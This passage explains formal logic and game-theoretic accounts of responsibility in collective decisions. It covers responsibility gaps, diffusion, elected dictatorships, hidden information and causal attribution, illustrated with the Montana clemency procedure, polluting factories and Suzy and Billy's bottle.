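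Suppose instead that they dress one after another, and each sees what the others are already wearing. Any order closes the gap, but some orders also bring diffusion:

| Order of dressing | Counterfactually responsible if the team fails |
|---|---|
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Ann, Charles, Bob | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Charles, Ann, Bob | Ann and Bob |
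| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |
| Charles, Bob, Ann | Ann |

If Ann dresses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. Bob might well leave the matching to Charles. If Ann dresses last, neither man can guarantee a match, because every match must include her. She can always copy one of them, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

No order of acting works this well for clemency, because the gap remains whichever official goes first. Having agents act in turn also can't remove diffusion that exists when they all act at once, because it never reduces the number of counterfactually responsible agents.

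### Why two agents leave no gap

Shi and Naumov prove that a tree with two agents has no gap if we count both counterfactual and combined responsibility. If the agent who made the deciding move always had the power to guarantee the result, that agent is responsible for seeing to it. If that agent lacked the power at some point, the other agent is counterfactually responsible, as the Board is for the release in w3.

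The theorem counts Nature as an agent, so it doesn't guarantee that a person is responsible for every outcome. Suppose a doctor gives the only available treatment, which sometimes fails, and the patient dies. The doctor could not have guaranteed a cure, so only Nature is responsible for the death. The tree has no gap, even though no person is responsible. That may be the right result when a death is due to bad luck.

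### The bill to bypass the Board

With three agents there can be a gap even under both definitions, as in Barry Beach's case. On 4 December 2014, some months after the Board had turned him down, Montana's House of Representatives received a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. Shi and Naumov add the Legislature's decision to the start of the tree. If the Legislature rejects the bill, the old procedure follows, with outcomes w1, w2 and w3. If it approves the bill, the Governor decides alone, either refusing clemency (w4) or granting it (w5).

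| Outcome | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| w1: the bill fails, the Board denies, prison | nobody | nobody |
| w2: the bill fails, the Governor refuses, prison | Governor | Governor |
| w3: the bill fails, Board and Governor agree, release | Board and Governor | nobody |
| w4: the bill passes, the Governor refuses, prison | Governor | Governor |
| w5: the bill passes, the Governor grants, release | Governor | nobody |

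In w1, neither the Legislature nor the Board could have guaranteed the prisoner's release, because the Governor might have refused clemency. The Governor could not have guaranteed it either, and he never got a turn. The Board made the deciding move, but at the start it could not guarantee imprisonment, because the Legislature could still take away the Board's veto. So nobody is responsible for the imprisonment under either definition.

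The Board's excuse is weak, because almost every procedure has some body that could have changed it beforehand. If we started the tree early enough, a Board with a veto would hardly ever be responsible for seeing to anything. The gap depends on where we start the tree as well as on Montana's law.

The House approved the bill in January 2015. Shi and Naumov remark that it thereby prevented the possible gap, perhaps without intending to.

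### Responsibility for the gap

When nobody is responsible for a result, somebody may still be responsible for that fact. The gap in the Legislature's tree contains only w1. The Legislature could have avoided w1 by approving the bill, and the Board could have avoided it by recommending clemency. Both are therefore counterfactually responsible for the gap, which makes them *second-order* responsible for the imprisonment. If nobody were responsible for the gap, there would be a second-order gap, and one could ask who was responsible for that.

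Shi and Naumov also use the term *higher-order responsibility* for responsibility for another agent's responsibility. If a prisoner escapes because a guard was negligent, and then murders someone, the prisoner is responsible for the murder and the guard is responsible for the prisoner's responsibility. Shi and Naumov think this concept helps when the agent that acted is a child, an animal or an autonomous machine, and we want to know whether the parent, owner or designer is responsible. But although an agent can be counterfactually responsible for another's responsibility, by failing to prevent it, it can never be responsible for *seeing to it*, because whether the other agent becomes responsible always depends partly on that agent's own choice.

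Jiang and Naumov illustrate the higher orders by adding a third factory, C, which also holds 20 kilograms of pollutant. The factories choose in the order A, B, C, and each sees the earlier choices. Counting only counterfactual responsibility, the verdicts depend on who dumps first:

| First factory to dump | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | first |
| B | B | second |
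| A | A | third |

If C is the only one to dump, it could have saved the fish and is responsible for their death in the ordinary way. If B dumps after A has refrained, B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because C might still have dumped. But B could have prevented the gap by refraining, because C would then have been responsible for any deaths.

A could not have guaranteed even that, because if A had refrained, B might have dumped, and again nobody would have been responsible for the death. But B would then have been responsible for the gap. By refraining, A could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for either the death or the gap, so A is third-order responsible.

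Jiang and Naumov compare this to a conference where a paper goes unreviewed. If a reviewer was assigned the paper and didn't review it, that reviewer is responsible. If the committee's chair never assigned the paper to anyone, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that gap. If the chair fell ill and nobody took over, nobody is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer, which is a second-order gap.

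Factory A does not fit the comparison, which suggests that higher-order responsibility is a matter of management. It is not a manager. It dumped poison that it knew was enough to kill the fish, yet its responsibility is the most remote of the three. The combined definition gives a more natural answer. The first factory to dump is responsible for seeing to the death because it had the power to guarantee the death from the start and made the deciding move. When both definitions are used, the example has no responsibility gap of any order.

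Shi and Naumov give an example in which both definitions together are not enough. A manager sends an order to one of two assembly lines, where workers handle the product in turn and any of them can ruin it beyond repair. Suppose each line has three workers. If the last one ruins the product, that worker could have prevented the damage and so is counterfactually responsible.

If the first worker on the line ruins the product, nobody is responsible under either definition. That worker could not have guaranteed a sound product, because the other two might have ruined it later. Nor could the worker have guaranteed a ruined product at the start, because the manager might have used the other line. As in the factories' case, the first worker is only third-order responsible. Longer lines produce gaps of any order. However long the line, the worker is directly responsible for the narrower fact that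 *this worker* ruined the product.

### How far the orders go

Shi and Naumov prove that a tree with *N* outcomes has no gap of order *N* − 1 or higher, provided the result was not certain from the start. This holds both for counterfactual responsibility alone and for the two kinds together.

The proof shows that each new order removes at least one outcome from the gap:

1. Suppose the gap is not empty. Some outcome lies outside it, and on the path to that outcome there is a move that removes the last possibility of ending in the gap.
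2. Just before that move, play could still have ended in the gap. If it had, the agent whose turn it was would have passed up a move that was certain to avoid the gap.
3. That agent would be counterfactually responsible for the gap, so the outcome in question does not belong to the gap of the next order.

The result holds in at most *N* − 1 outcomes, so after *N* − 1 rounds none are left.

Jiang and Naumov prove a much tighter limit for procedures in which *n* agents act once each, in a fixed order. If at least one combination of choices avoids the harm, the gap of order *n* is empty. This is because, if everyone except the last agent kept to one such combination, the last agent could have prevented the harm. If everyone except the last two kept to it, the first of those two could have kept to it as well, and then either no harm would have occurred or the last agent would have been responsible.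 The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first. With twenty agents who each have two options, Shi and Naumov's limit is 1,048,575, while Jiang and Naumov's is 20.

Both limits assume that agents see all earlier moves. Without that assumption, a gap can persist at every order.

These theorems guarantee that somebody is responsible for something, but the definitions don't specify whether third-order responsibility matters more or less than the ordinary kind. If a factory is third-order responsible for dead fish, someone still has to decide whether it should pay for them.

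### Blaming a group

Another way to fill a gap is to hold several agents responsible together. On the usual definition, a group is counterfactually responsible for a result if its members could jointly have guaranteed that it would not happen, and no smaller group within it could have done so. Suppose factory A refrains and then B and C both dump. Neither B nor C could have saved the fish alone, but they could have agreed not to dump, so they are responsible as a group.

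Jiang and Naumov object that this brings back diffusion, since B and C can each blame the other. Under second-order responsibility, only B is responsible. That seems right about the death, because the fish would have died whatever C did, although C still seems at fault for dumping poison into the river. Shi and Naumov mention a different worry from the philosophical literature, that it is unclear why several agents should count as one if they share no goal and never communicated.

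The Legislature's tree gives another reason to prefer higher-order responsibility. When the bill fails and the Board denies clemency, two minimal groups could have freed the prisoner. One is the Legislature and the Governor, and the other is the Board and the Governor. The Governor belongs to both even though he never had a turn, and even if he was eager to grant clemency. Only the Legislature and the Board, the two agents that made a choice, have second-order responsibility.

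### Dictators, elected or not

A designer might want a procedure that has no gaps in the first place. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* characterises such procedures exactly, under these conditions:

- The decision is yes or no.
- Everyone sees all earlier moves, although several agents may act at once at any stage.
- Only counterfactual responsibility counts.
- There must be a responsible agent whichever answer the procedure produces, whether it is good or bad.

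An agent is a *dictator* at a point if it can guarantee "yes" from there and can also guarantee "no". A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path passes through a point where some agent is a dictator. Different paths may have different dictators, and they need not be chosen by a vote. The theorem is that a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

One direction is easy to prove, because an agent on the path who could have guaranteed either answer could have prevented the actual one. For the other direction, suppose that a procedure has no gaps, and take the earliest point on a path where any agent can guarantee an answer. Say that Ann can guarantee "yes" there. If she can't also guarantee "no", play can continue to a "yes" along a path where she can always guarantee "yes" but never "no". Nobody could guarantee "no" before that point, and nobody else can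 after it, because Ann can still guarantee "yes". Nobody is then responsible for the "yes", which contradicts the assumption that there are no gaps. Ann can therefore guarantee both answers, so she is a dictator.

In one example, a Dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee either answer. Under this definition, the Dean is still responsible for the committee's decision, because the Dean could have decided the question either way.

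The theorem fails when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose Bob strikes out one of "yes", "no" and "maybe", and Carol chooses between the other two. Bob could have prevented any answer by striking it out, so there is no gap. There is also no dictator, because neither of them can ever guarantee whichever of the three answers they want.

The salsa example, where every order closed the gap, is consistent with the theorem. The theorem covers both answers, but Jiang and Naumov count gaps only for the undesirable result. If Ann dresses first and Bob matches her, the team qualifies, and no single person could have guaranteed that it wouldn't, so there is a gap for the good result. If Ann dresses last, she can always either match one of the men or choose a colour neither is wearing. This makes her a dictator, so there is no gap for either result.

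### Avoiding diffusion

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which agents act in turn, see all earlier moves, and choose among two or more possible decisions. They prove that if such a procedure never makes two agents counterfactually responsible for the same decision, it is an elected dictatorship, and if it also has only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

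The formal proof is long, but the clemency procedure shows its main idea. The Board can settle the matter with a "no" or pass it to the Governor, who still has a choice. If the Governor says "yes", either of them could have prevented that outcome. To avoid this, a procedure must let an agent who does not make the decision choose only who will make it.

The converse is false, as the United States' procedure for passing laws shows. Congress rejects a bill or sends it to the President, who signs or vetoes it, and after a veto Congress can override the President or let the bill die. If we treat Congress as one agent, it is a dictator from the start, because it can reject any bill and can pass any bill by overriding a veto. But if Congress fails to override a veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. The President could have signed it, and Congress could have overridden him. (The paper's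 introduction says that this procedure is not an elected dictatorship, but under the paper's own definition it is one.)

The table compares several procedures from these two papers with Montana's old one. In the simplified Senate, two senators vote by paper ballot and the Vice President breaks a tie. In the missile procedure, the President authorises a launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment.

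| Procedure | Gap | Diffusion | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and committee | never | never | Dean, from the start |
| Congress and President | never | when Congress fails to override a veto | Congress, from the start |
| Simplified Senate | when the senators agree | never | Vice President, after a tie |
| Missile launch | when there is no launch | when there is a launch | nobody |
| Montana before 2015 | when the Board denies | when the prisoner goes free | Governor, after a recommendation |

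The simplified Senate avoids diffusion without being an elected dictatorship. This is possible because the theorem on diffusion covers only agents who act in turn, and the senators vote at the same time. A majority vote by paper ballot among three or more people also avoids diffusion, but only because no voter is ever individually responsible for anything.

For yes-or-no decisions made in turn, the two theorems together imply that a procedure with no diffusion for either answer also has no gaps. The reverse does not hold, since the procedure involving Congress and the President has no gaps but allows diffusion.

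### Checking a procedure by computer

If we have the whole game tree, Shi's algorithm can find the gaps quickly. But the tree may be enormous, so Jiang and Naumov consider procedures described by a formula that specifies which combinations of choices are acceptable. Each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and only unacceptable results count.

Computer scientists classify problems like these by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in the question. A Π₂ question has the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* such that a certain condition holds?" A Π₃ question adds another "for every" after the "there is", and so on. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No known method solves the complete problems of these classes in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

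| Question about the procedure | Complete for |
|---|---|
| Is it free of diffusion? | Π₂ |
| Is it free of gaps? | Π₃ |
| Is it free of both? | Π₂ |
| Does it have no gap of order *d*? | Π with number 2*d* + 1 |

The question about gaps is in Π₃ because of the definition of counterfactual responsibility. The question is whether, *for every* unacceptable combination of choices, *there is* an agent with an alternative that would have prevented it *for every* choice the later agents might make. The last row gives Jiang and Naumov's result for gaps of order *d*. Each further order adds one more "there is" and one more "for every".

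Surprisingly, checking for both faults is easier than checking for gaps alone. If a procedure has neither fault, exactly one agent is responsible for each unacceptable result. Once an agent who could have prevented such a result has chosen, later agents cannot influence whether the result occurs, because otherwise one of them could become responsible too. It is therefore enough to check one later course of events instead of all of them.

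A designer can try every order when a procedure is as small as the Montana tree, which has three outcomes, or the salsa team's, which has six possible orders and 27 combinations of costumes. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designing responsible procedures takes ingenuity and can't be done by brute force. This is true of procedures with very many agents, but their result concerns the hardest cases.

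### What a designer gives up

Deciding which faults to accept is harder. Shi and Naumov explain that many states require a board's support for clemency to prevent corruption and favouritism by the Governor. But under the theorem on elected dictatorships, a yes-or-no procedure has no gaps only if it always reaches a point where one agent controls the whole decision. The Board's veto is meant to prevent this. Montana's law of 2015 closed the gap by giving the Governor the final decision in every case, which made one official clearly responsible but removed a check on his power.

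Removing both gaps and diffusion also doesn't ensure that the right person is responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a real accident in which one author's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car and broke his neck. In their model, a collision happens if and only if the uncle brakes, so he alone is responsible. The model has no gap and no diffusion, yet many people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely. We would have to start the model earlier to include the lorry driver's choice of following distance.

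A designer who wants to keep a veto can count more than one kind of responsibility. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* concludes that procedures without gaps or dictators require other forms of responsibility. Under Shi and Naumov's two definitions, somebody was already responsible for every outcome of Montana's old procedure. The same is true of any procedure in which only two agents can affect the result, so a designer can preserve this guarantee by leaving a third agent out of the decision.

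## When earlier moves are hidden

The theorems that limit responsibility gaps assume that every agent sees all earlier moves before choosing. Suppose instead Montana's Board puts its decision in a sealed envelope, and the Governor has to sign his own decision before opening it. He still moves second, but he knows no more than if he had moved first.

Game theorists call this *imperfect information*. The model is still a tree, but it also marks which points an agent cannot tell apart when it chooses, usually by joining them with a dashed line. The agent must have the same options at all of these points, since otherwise it could tell them apart by its options.

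### Drawing straws

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* illustrates the problem with drawing straws. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one so that only the tops show, and Bob loses if he draws the short one. Bob has two decision points, one with the short straw on the left and one with it on the right, and he can't tell them apart. At each point, one of his options wins. The rules of backward induction ignore his uncertainty, so they imply that he has the power to avoid losing. He would then be counterfactually responsible whenever he drew the short straw, even though he had no way of knowing which straw to draw.

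van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games*, analyze a game of the same shape. In their terms, Bob knows *de dicto* that he has a winning move, but he doesn't know *de re* of either move that it wins.

A *uniform strategy* chooses the same action at all points the agent cannot tell apart. Bob has two, "draw the left straw" and "draw the right straw". "Draw whichever straw is long" is a strategy in the tree, but Bob can't carry it out because he can't tell which straw is long. Neither of his uniform strategies works at both points, so he lacks the power, in any sense that matters for blame, to avoid losing.

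In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) hold that an agent is to blame for an outcome only if she knew which strategy would have prevented it. In their example, a truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car sees the truck's flashing lights and knows that she can avoid a crash either by slowing down or by accelerating, but she doesn't know the truck's speed and so can't tell which would work. She slows down and they collide. She isn't to blame, although accelerating would have prevented the crash. A self-driving car in her place receives the truck's speed by radio and calculates that it should accelerate. If it slows down instead, it is to blame for the crash.

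An agent can be to blame for a result without knowing that it occurred. A murderer is to blame for a death even if he never learns that his victim died. But an agent that is to blame must have known before acting that it would be to blame if the result occurred, because its strategy would have worked in every situation it couldn't rule out.

### Choosing not to know

This makes ignorance an excuse, but an agent who chose to be ignorant can still be responsible. Suppose the driver's car could have received the signal, but she had switched off the radio. A tree that starts earlier includes that choice. If the signal was sure to arrive, she had a uniform strategy at that point for avoiding the crash. She could have left the radio on and then done whatever the truck's speed required. She is therefore counterfactually responsible for the crash.

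A Governor can exploit the rule more successfully. Suppose he may open the Board's envelope before he signs, but he refuses clemency without opening it. The Board had recommended clemency, so he could have freed the prisoner by reading the recommendation and granting it. But while the envelope was closed, he couldn't rule out a denial, in which case nothing he did would have freed the prisoner. He therefore had no strategy that he knew would work, so he isn't counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment, although he would have been if he had read the recommendation and then refused. Seeing-to-it seems better suited to this case, because the Governor knew that his refusal would keep the prisoner in prison whatever the envelope contained.

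### A definition for several steps

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) extends the knowledge requirement to agents who act over time. As in the usual definition, a responsible group has no unneeded members, but it must also have been able to prevent the result given what its members knew at the time.

In their example, a king's cup of wine passes four community leaders in turn. North can add 1 gram of poison and East 3 grams. West can then add 3 grams of an antidote and South 5 grams. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either left over will kill the king. Nobody sees what anyone else adds. All four add their full amounts, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

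No leader alone could have saved him. But West and South together could have, if West had added his pill and South had not. This would have left at most 3 grams of either substance whatever was already in the cup, so they didn't need to know what North and East had done. The other responsible groups are North and South, East and South, and the trio of North, East and West.

The formal version of this definition has a flaw. It requires the strategy to be uniform, but requires it to succeed only from the point that play actually reached. If Alice's short straw is on the right, "draw the left straw" is uniform and works from where Bob is, so the formula makes Bob responsible for losing. This is the opposite of what Yazdanpanah and colleagues want. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) calls this kind of ability *objective*. Ability is *subjective* if the strategy succeeds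 from every point the agent considers possible.

Baier and colleagues use the subjective test for what they call strategic responsibility, so Bob is not strategically responsible. They also define causal responsibility, which amounts to passive responsibility, to cover agents who could have changed the result but didn't know how. Bob and Alice are both causally responsible for Bob drawing the short straw. Alice is responsible because Bob would have drawn the long one if she had held the straws the other way round.

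### Forgetting and recovering

Forgetting causes another problem. Suppose Bob sees where Alice puts the short straw but forgets before he has to draw. While he is watching, "draw the left straw" is a uniform strategy that works from the only point he considers possible. Even the subjective test therefore counts him as responsible if he loses, although he will be guessing when he draws.

We could try to fix this by counting a strategy only if the agent would know at every later step that it was still going to work. That excuses the forgetful Bob, but it can also excuse too much. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* considers an agent who will be confused for one step but knows that it will recover. Bob would be in this position if Alice sometimes held two short straws. This time he sees that one straw is long. He will forget this for a moment, but Alice will show him the straws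 again before he draws. During that moment he can't rule out two short straws, so he doesn't know that any strategy will work. Under the stricter rule, then, he doesn't have the power to win when the game starts. If he forfeits at once, he isn't responsible for losing, even though he knew he could win by waiting, looking again and drawing the long straw.

The confusion matters only if Bob has to choose before he recovers the information he needs. Checking whether his strategy is uniform, or whether he is certain of success at every step, doesn't settle this.

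The problem disappears for agents who never forget. Van Benthem and Liu show that if such an agent knows at the start what a plan will achieve, it still knows this halfway through. Baier and colleagues assume perfect memory for this kind of reason, whereas Yazdanpanah and colleagues use strategies that depend only on the present state.

Forgetting can also remove a power completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) discusses an absent-minded driver who has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, and if he passes both he ends up at a motel. He can't tell the exits apart, so his only uniform strategies are to always exit or never exit, and neither gets him home. If he ends up at the motel, he isn't counterfactually responsible for failing to get home, even though he drove past the right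 exit.

### Gaps that never close

With full information, a tree with two agents has no gap if we count both counterfactual and combined responsibility, and a gap of sufficiently high order is always empty. Shi and Naumov show that neither result holds when moves are hidden. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the coins match. Neither player could have guaranteed a match or a mismatch, so nobody is responsible for the match, and the gap consists of the two matching outcomes. Being responsible for the gap would mean being responsible for those same two outcomes, so nobody is responsible for the gap either. The second-order gap is therefore identical to the first, and so is every higher-order gap.

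Passive responsibility would close this gap, since either player could have prevented the match by choosing differently. But it would make both responsible for a coincidence neither could foresee.

Hidden moves also complicate the link between gaps and elected dictatorships, in which every path reaches a point where one agent can secure either answer. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* proves that with imperfect information, the yes-or-no procedures without gaps include all elected dictatorships of one kind, along with some other procedures. They all belong to a second, broader kind of elected dictatorship, which also includes some procedures with gaps.

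Comparing a strict kind of elected dictatorship with a loose one shows how this happens. In the strict kind, the agent must *know how* to secure each answer, while in the loose kind it only needs to have a strategy for each, even if it can't identify them. A strict elected dictatorship has no gaps, because the agent knew how to prevent whatever answer came out. Every procedure without gaps is a loose elected dictatorship, because it would still have no gaps if everyone could see everything, and then the theorem for full information applies.

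The straws example shows that a loose elected dictatorship can have responsibility gaps. Once Alice has arranged the straws, Bob has a strategy for winning and another for losing, but he can't identify either, so nobody is responsible for the result.

A procedure can also have no gaps without being a strict elected dictatorship. Suppose a clerk sends an application to either Ann or Carl. If Carl gets it, he can reject or approve it. If he approves it, the file still goes to Ann, but she can't change the result. Ann can't tell from the outside whether a file came from Carl or the clerk. She can reject it unopened, or open it and, if the decision is hers, approve or reject it.

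Suppose the clerk sends the file to Ann and she rejects it unopened. She is responsible for the rejection because she knew how to secure approval by opening the file and approving the application if the decision was hers. But she didn't know how to secure a rejection, because Carl might already have approved it. Nobody on this path knew how to secure both answers, yet every result of the procedure has somebody responsible for it.

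### Who sees to it that heads appears

Counterfactual responsibility can be adapted to hidden moves by requiring a uniform strategy. Shi and Naumov find that their combined notion of seeing-to-it is much harder to adapt. Its first condition, lasting power to guarantee the result, can also use uniform strategies, but the deciding move causes difficulty.

They return to the two coins, but with the result "at least one coin shows heads". Each player can guarantee this by choosing heads. Suppose both do so at practically the same time. One of them has to come first in the tree, so we say that one player chose a picosecond earlier. Her choice made the result certain, so she alone made the deciding move and is responsible for seeing to the result, even though both players did the same thing with the same knowledge. In the single-step table, both see to it.

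Shi and Naumov's first repair requires the agent to make the deciding move *knowingly*. The agent's action must rule out failure from every point the agent can't tell apart from the actual one, and failure must still have been possible from at least one of these points. The second player now qualifies, because he didn't know whether the other coin showed tails.

But suppose someone sprays a motionless insect with insecticide, not knowing whether it is asleep or already dead, and it is in fact dead. The new definition makes her responsible for its death, because for all she knew it was alive and her spray would have killed it.

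Shi and Naumov then try a stricter condition, that the agent *consciously* made the deciding move, which also requires that failure was still possible from the point actually reached. This clears the person with the insecticide, because the insect could no longer survive. But it also clears the second coin player, because one coin already showed heads.

| Deciding move | Second player, both choose heads | Person who sprays the dead insect |
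|---|---|---|
| Original | not responsible | not responsible |
| Knowingly | responsible | responsible |
| Consciously | not responsible | not responsible |
| What Shi and Naumov want | responsible | not responsible |

The two columns agree for every version because the trees are the same. Replacing "heads" with "dead" for the first move and with "spray" for the second turns the coin game into the insect story. Any definition that uses only the tree must give both agents the same verdict. Shi and Naumov conclude that no proper definition of seeing-to-it can be based on the tree alone when moves are hidden.

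They suggest that the tree conflates the order of the moves with what the agents know. The dashed line means that the second agent doesn't know what the first did, but it doesn't show whether the moves were practically simultaneous or a day apart. One remedy they propose is to let events happen in the middle of the game, so that the insect can die before anybody sprays it.

The argument is valid, but it depends on wanting different verdicts in the two cases, and Baier and colleagues give a reason to doubt that we should. They imagine two assassins who shoot a victim at the same time, neither knowing about the other, and say that we would hold both responsible even if physics determined which bullet arrived first. The second bullet may then hit someone who is already dead, just as the spray hits a dead insect. If the second assassin is still responsible, the victim's earlier death isn't enough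 to excuse him. It may matter more that the assassins shoot at the same moment, which a model with truly simultaneous moves could represent.

### Hidden moves, plans and aims

The waiting Governor conceals something, but not a move. In w1 he hasn't made one, and the Montana tree has no dashed lines because each agent sees everything that has been done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes uncertainty about which moves players have made from uncertainty about what they will do and uncertainty about their payoffs, meaning how much they value each outcome. These correspond to three kinds of concealment:

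- **A hidden move** is something an agent has done that others can't see, like the way Alice arranged the straws.
- **A hidden plan** is what an agent would do at a point that play may never reach, like the Governor's intention to refuse.
- **A hidden aim** is what an agent wants, like the Governor's wish that the prisoner should stay in prison.

Dashed lines and uniform strategies represent only hidden moves. To represent hidden plans, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) adds a list of which agents know which other agents' strategies. An agent can't tell apart two assignments of strategies that differ only in strategies it doesn't know. This lets us state that the Board doesn't know whether the Governor is hostile or willing, but it doesn't let us state whether a hostile Governor is responsible for anything.

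We could also turn the plan into a hidden move by letting the Governor secretly fix his answer before the Board meets. The outcome w1 then splits into two, one for each Governor, and a definition can treat them differently. But this assumes that forming a plan is an action, which critics of strategic seeing-to-it deny. The new tree is also the same as the tree of the two coins, with refusal and denial in place of heads. A hostile Governor who has already fixed his answer has made the deciding move, and a Board that then denies clemency is in the position of the second coin player or the person with the insecticide.

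Game theorists use Bayesian games to model hidden aims because, as *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains, ordinary game trees cannot represent uncertainty about the game's structure. Knowing a rational agent's aim helps others predict its plan, but inferring the aim from the plan is less reliable. A Governor who plans to refuse clemency, for example, may only want to please his party. Unlike uniform strategies, the intention operators of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen can describe this difference between a plan and the aim behind it.

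All of these models describe what the agents don't know, but the judge may also lack information. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume a judge who sees the whole history, and they suggest studying two kinds of judge who see only part of it. A cautious judge holds an agent responsible only if the agent is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, while a credulous judge does so if the agent is responsible in at least one. If w1 is split in two and only the hostile Governor is responsible, a cautious judge holds neither Governor responsible and a credulous judge holds both responsible.

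## Causal accounts and degrees of responsibility

Most of the definitions so far depend on what agents had the power to do. A rival approach traces the result back to the moves that produced it. Philosophers call this relation between particular events *actual causation*. Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in Situation Calculus*, contrasts general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, with questions of actual causation, such as whether a certain accident caused John's paralysis.

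On the simplest test, an event is a *but-for cause* of a result if the result would not have happened without it. This test misses a cause when a backup would have produced the same result. If Jones had not killed Smith on his own, Black would have made him do it, so Jones's act is not a but-for cause of Smith's death. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore allow us to hold some other facts fixed when we ask what would have happened without the act. If we hold fixed the fact that Black did nothing and remove Jones's act, Smith lives, so the act is a cause of his death.

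### Two ways to break a bottle

Karimian and colleagues look instead for the smallest sets of moves that were enough to produce the result. They use a version of the Suzy and Billy puzzle in which Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy needs only one. Both children choose at the same time at each step:

| Step | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up her stones | does something else |
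| 2 | throws | picks up his stone |
| 3 | does something else | does something else |
| 4 | throws, and the bottle breaks | throws, and the bottle breaks |

The method has three stages:

1. Find the step that made the result true, after which it stayed true. Here it is step 4.
2. Replace as many of that step's moves as possible with "wait", a move that has no effects, while the remaining moves still produce the result. Either child's throw is enough, so there are two smallest sets.
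3. For each set, find the earlier step that made those moves possible and sufficient, and repeat.

This gives two causal chains. In one, Suzy picks up her stones and throws twice, and in the other, Billy picks up his stone and throws once. Step 3 is in neither chain. Both children are causally responsible, although neither throw at step 4 is a but-for cause. They are not causally responsible *as a group*, because no chain contains moves by both.

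If Suzy had thrown at steps 2 and 3, the bottle would already have been broken when Billy threw at step 4, so his throw would not belong to any chain.

The method resembles contributive responsibility, but its sets contain only moves that agents made, not whole strategies. An unused plan like Black's therefore cannot be a cause.

### Waiting as a choice but not a cause

Karimian and colleagues count waiting as a choice, but never as an actual cause. Under their definition, an agent is causally responsible only if it contributes a move other than waiting to some complete chain. If a patient dies because nobody treats her, the smallest sufficient set of moves is empty, so no agent is causally responsible for her death.

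To cover such agents, they keep passive responsibility as a separate, strategic notion. They also define *combined* responsibility, which requires both kinds (and is unrelated to Shi and Naumov's combined definition). In their example, two killers each add half a lethal dose to a drink, and a waiter serves it. A guard could have intervened but doesn't. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have. The result in question is an attempted murder:

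| Who | Causal | Passive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

The account clears the waiter only because the second killer was ready to replace him. That verdict looks right if he didn't know about the poison, but it doesn't depend on what he knew. A waiter who knew everything would also be cleared, and one who knew nothing would have combined responsibility if nobody was ready to replace him. Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that their account still needs to include agents' knowledge and intentions.

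Their account covers only results that were false at first and then became true, so it can't be applied directly to the prisoner's *staying* in prison. We can ask instead who caused his application to fail. In w1 the Board's denial caused the failure. The Governor made no move, so he is not causally responsible, whatever he was planning.

In w2, the Governor's refusal caused the application to fail, but the Board's recommendation is also part of the causal chain because it made the refusal possible. Similarly, a guard who loads a gun helps cause the death when another guard fires it. The Board is therefore causally responsible for the failure of an application it supported. Combined responsibility corrects this by excluding the Board, since the application would also have failed if the Board had denied it.

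But combined responsibility also has a problem in w1: if the Governor was hostile, nobody has it. The Board could not then have saved the application by recommending clemency, so it isn't passively responsible, and the Governor isn't causally responsible. The Governor's unused plan excuses the Board, just as Black's plan excuses Jones, without making the Governor responsible.

### Dividing responsibility between agents

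Baier and colleagues assign responsibility to groups first and then divide it among the members. They define three notions, each for groups with no unneeded members:

- **Forward responsibility.** From the start, the group can guarantee that the result will not happen.
- **Strategic backward responsibility.** At some point on the path of play, the group could have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
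- **Causal backward responsibility.** This is passive responsibility applied to a group, with chance events held fixed as well as the other agents' strategies.

The first notion, forward responsibility, concerns the whole game, and the other two concern one play of it. Baier and colleagues prove that, if agents never forget, a group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every play that ends in the result, and no smaller group within it does. For imprisonment in Montana, the only group with forward responsibility is the Board and the Governor together. That pair is strategically responsible in w1, and the Governor alone is strategically responsible in w2.

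Causal backward responsibility in w1 depends on the Governor's strategy. If he was willing to grant clemency, the Board could have freed the prisoner by recommending it, so the Board alone is responsible. If he was hostile, neither the Board nor the Governor could have changed the result alone, but they could have done so together, so they are responsible as a pair.

Baier and colleagues divide a group's responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a standard way of sharing out a joint gain or cost. Let *g*(*C*) be 1 if the set of agents *C* contains a responsible group, and 0 otherwise. We add the agents one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's share is the average amount by which adding it raises *g*.

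With two agents there are only two orders, so the Board's share is

½ [*g*(Board) − *g*(nobody)] + ½ [*g*(both) − *g*(Governor)].

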